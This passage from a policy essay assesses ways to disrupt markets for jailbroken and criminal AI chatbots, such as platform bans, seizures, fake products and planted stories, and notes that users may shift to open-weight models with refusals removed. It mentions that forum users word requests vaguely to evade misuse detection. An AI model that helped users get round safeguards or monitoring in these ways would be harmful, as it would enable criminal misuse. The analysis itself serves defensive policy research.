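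A platform's rules have little effect unless it enforces them. X banned jailbreaking in its terms from January 2026, but no figures on enforcement seem to be available. Despite Poe's rules, one seller kept a demonstration of a criminal chatbot there for months in 2023. Vu and colleagues found that Discord, by contrast, often banned booters' channels quickly, and that the sellers had far more subscribers on Telegram. Jailbreakers could also turn to Telegram if Discord became stricter with them.

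### How well the results carry over

| Intervention | Target | Measured effect | Duration | Strength of evidence for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, 2016 | Advertising and discussion | Attacks down 30% | 13 weeks | Weak: other police action overlapped, and free prompts need no advertising |
| NCA warning adverts, 2017–18 | People searching for booters | Growth stopped in Britain but not in the US | Little longer than the campaign | Weak: the warning relied on the attacks being illegal |
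| FBI seizures and arrests, 2018 | Sellers | Attacks down 32% | 10 weeks | Moderate for paid services, very weak for free prompts |
| Seizures of 2022–23 | Sellers | Down 20–40% after the first wave, no clear change after the second | Up to 6 weeks | Moderate for paid services, very weak for free prompts |
| Operation Onymous, 2014 | Drug markets | Many dealers retired, but prices didn't rise | Short | Weak: drugs are physical goods |
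| Reddit bans, 2015 | Hate communities | At least 80% less hate speech from members who stayed | Months | Moderate for communities, weak for individual use |
| Storm-2139 lawsuit, 2024–25 | Sellers of stolen AI access | None published | Unknown | Directly relevant, but no measured outcome |
| Ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak, 2025 | A jailbreaking community | None published | Unknown | Directly relevant, but no measured outcome |

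Booters may be unusually easy to disrupt. In slides about their study, Collier and colleagues call it "unusual" that interventions work. They recommend targeting the people who manage the servers, because that work is tedious and low-status. A booter also needs a website and a way to take payments, while a jailbreak prompt needs none of these and can be shared again from one saved copy.

A service like Kriminal is much more like a booter. It has a website, takes payments and depends on accounts with AI companies. Closing a large supplier can affect many smaller sellers at once. When police seized the 48 booters, automated requests to them fell by about 80% within a week. Some of those requests came from smaller booters that resold the seized booters' attacks. If xAI closed every account that Kriminal uses, all of Kriminal's customers would lose Grok on the same day. But Kriminal already offers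 models from several companies, so xAI would need its competitors to close Kriminal's accounts at the same time.

Closing every criminal seller would affect only some of the people using AI for crime. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than tools made for criminals. The safeguards and monitoring on ordinary chatbots affect more of these people than a police operation against another tool like WormGPT would.

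### Fake products and planted stories

Dupont and colleagues suggest making criminals trust one another less. They propose that police identify the most influential AI enthusiasts on cybercrime forums and the places where buyers gather. Police could then damage the reputations of established sellers, flood the markets with fake products, and plant stories about criminals caught because they used AI. The researchers call anything that slows the spread of an innovation in this way a "change retardant".

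The NCA tried something similar before the December 2022 seizures, setting up fake booters that gave people who registered a warning instead of an attack. The sites received 7,001 visits over about two months but were mostly inactive about a week after traffic peaked. The NCA revealed the operation the following March, and forum members warned one another to stay away from such sites. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary from the Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that the real purpose was to make people wonder whether the next booter would also belong to the police. Nobody can say how much the fake sites achieved, because they coincided with the seizures.

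The proposal to flood markets relies on the lemons argument, that honest sellers leave when buyers can't tell them from cheats. Suppose a market has 60 honest sellers and 40 cheats, and honest sellers can survive as long as they make up at least 40% of the market. Police would need to add more than 50 fake sellers to drive them out. But if honest sellers had enough customers to survive at 4%, police would need to add more than 1,400.

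Criminal AI markets already contain many fakes that the police did not create. Some of the sellers whom Lin and colleagues paid in 2023 sent nothing, and some forum members in 2025 suspected that criminal AI services were police traps or contained hidden ways to steal their data. If the police added more fakes, they would mostly catch beginners. Experienced buyers could ask for a free trial or use a seller they know, so the best-known criminal services might even gain customers.

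Flooding free communities with useless prompts would waste only a little of users' time. If fakes cut the share of prompts that work from one in ten to one in 50, someone choosing at random would need 50 attempts on average instead of ten, which would take perhaps an hour or two. Votes and comments would soon help people avoid the fakes. AI companies and researchers who collect prompts to improve safeguards would also have to sort through them.

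Some of the ethical problems are harder to avoid:

- A fake that gives useful criminal help makes the police accomplices, while one that takes money and provides nothing is a fraud on the buyer.
- Some buyers are journalists, researchers or curious teenagers, and an offer from the police may tempt people who wouldn't otherwise have bought anything. Vu and colleagues mention entrapment as a concern about undercover sites generally.
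- A false accusation against a seller could lead other criminals to attack that person, or somebody they mistake for them.
- Security companies and journalists quote forum posts, so a planted story could end up misleading the public about what AI can do.

The NCA avoided the worst of these by carrying out no attacks and telling visitors the truth once they registered. Police could also discredit criminal AI products honestly by buying them, testing them and publishing the results where customers will see them. Lin and colleagues' findings would make effective publicity, since one paid service produced code that compiled for only 5% of malware requests. But publishing all the results would also show buyers which products work best, so police might want to publish only the failures.

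Fear can change how people jailbreak without stopping them. Dupont and colleagues found that forum members generally believed OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the police. One told others to imagine they were in an investigator's office whenever they started a chatbot conversation. Members also advised each other to word their requests as vaguely as possible. If planted stories made more people do this, companies might find misuse harder to detect.

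### Open-weight models as a substitute

These closures cannot take an open-weight model away from someone who has downloaded it. If jailbreaks of mainstream chatbots become scarce, people will probably switch mainly to open-weight models, so the value of a closure depends heavily on how good those models are.

Using benchmark scores, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity, which matters more for hacking, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

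If Epoch AI is right, the best open-weight model in mid-October 2026 was roughly as capable as the best closed models had been in March or April. Stopping every jailbreak of closed models would therefore delay the access of a hacker who can use open-weight models to new abilities by about half a year. That could still be very useful, because defenders can use the stronger closed models during those months to find and fix software flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The delay matters most when a new model is far better than the last one, as Mythos was at exploiting flaws in Firefox.

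Customers of the weaker criminal services might benefit from moving elsewhere. The code on Kriminal's website listed versions of Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025. Someone who lost access to Kriminal in late 2026 and switched to a leading open-weight model would probably get better answers.

However, these comparisons are between the best models, which are often too large to run on an ordinary computer. A displaced user might have to settle for a smaller model that is much further behind, or rent computing power from a company that could monitor or suspend them. They may also have to remove the model's refusals or find a version with them already removed. Such versions are easy to find, but many are small or old.

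To measure whether jailbreakers switch to uncensored models after a large closure, researchers could compare downloads of those models with downloads of the ordinary versions before and after it. If only the uncensored versions were downloaded more, some jailbreakers had probably switched. A popular new release could hide the effect, and any number of people can use one download, so it would be better to combine download counts with surveys or forum posts.

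Closing paid services may be worthwhile even if skilled users all switch to open-weight models. Vu and colleagues argue that it would be a success if denial-of-service attacks were limited to skilled individuals instead of being sold to a mass market. The same could be true of jailbroken chatbots while running a good uncensored model takes money and some technical skill. If running one becomes as easy as installing an app, closing the sellers will make much less difference.
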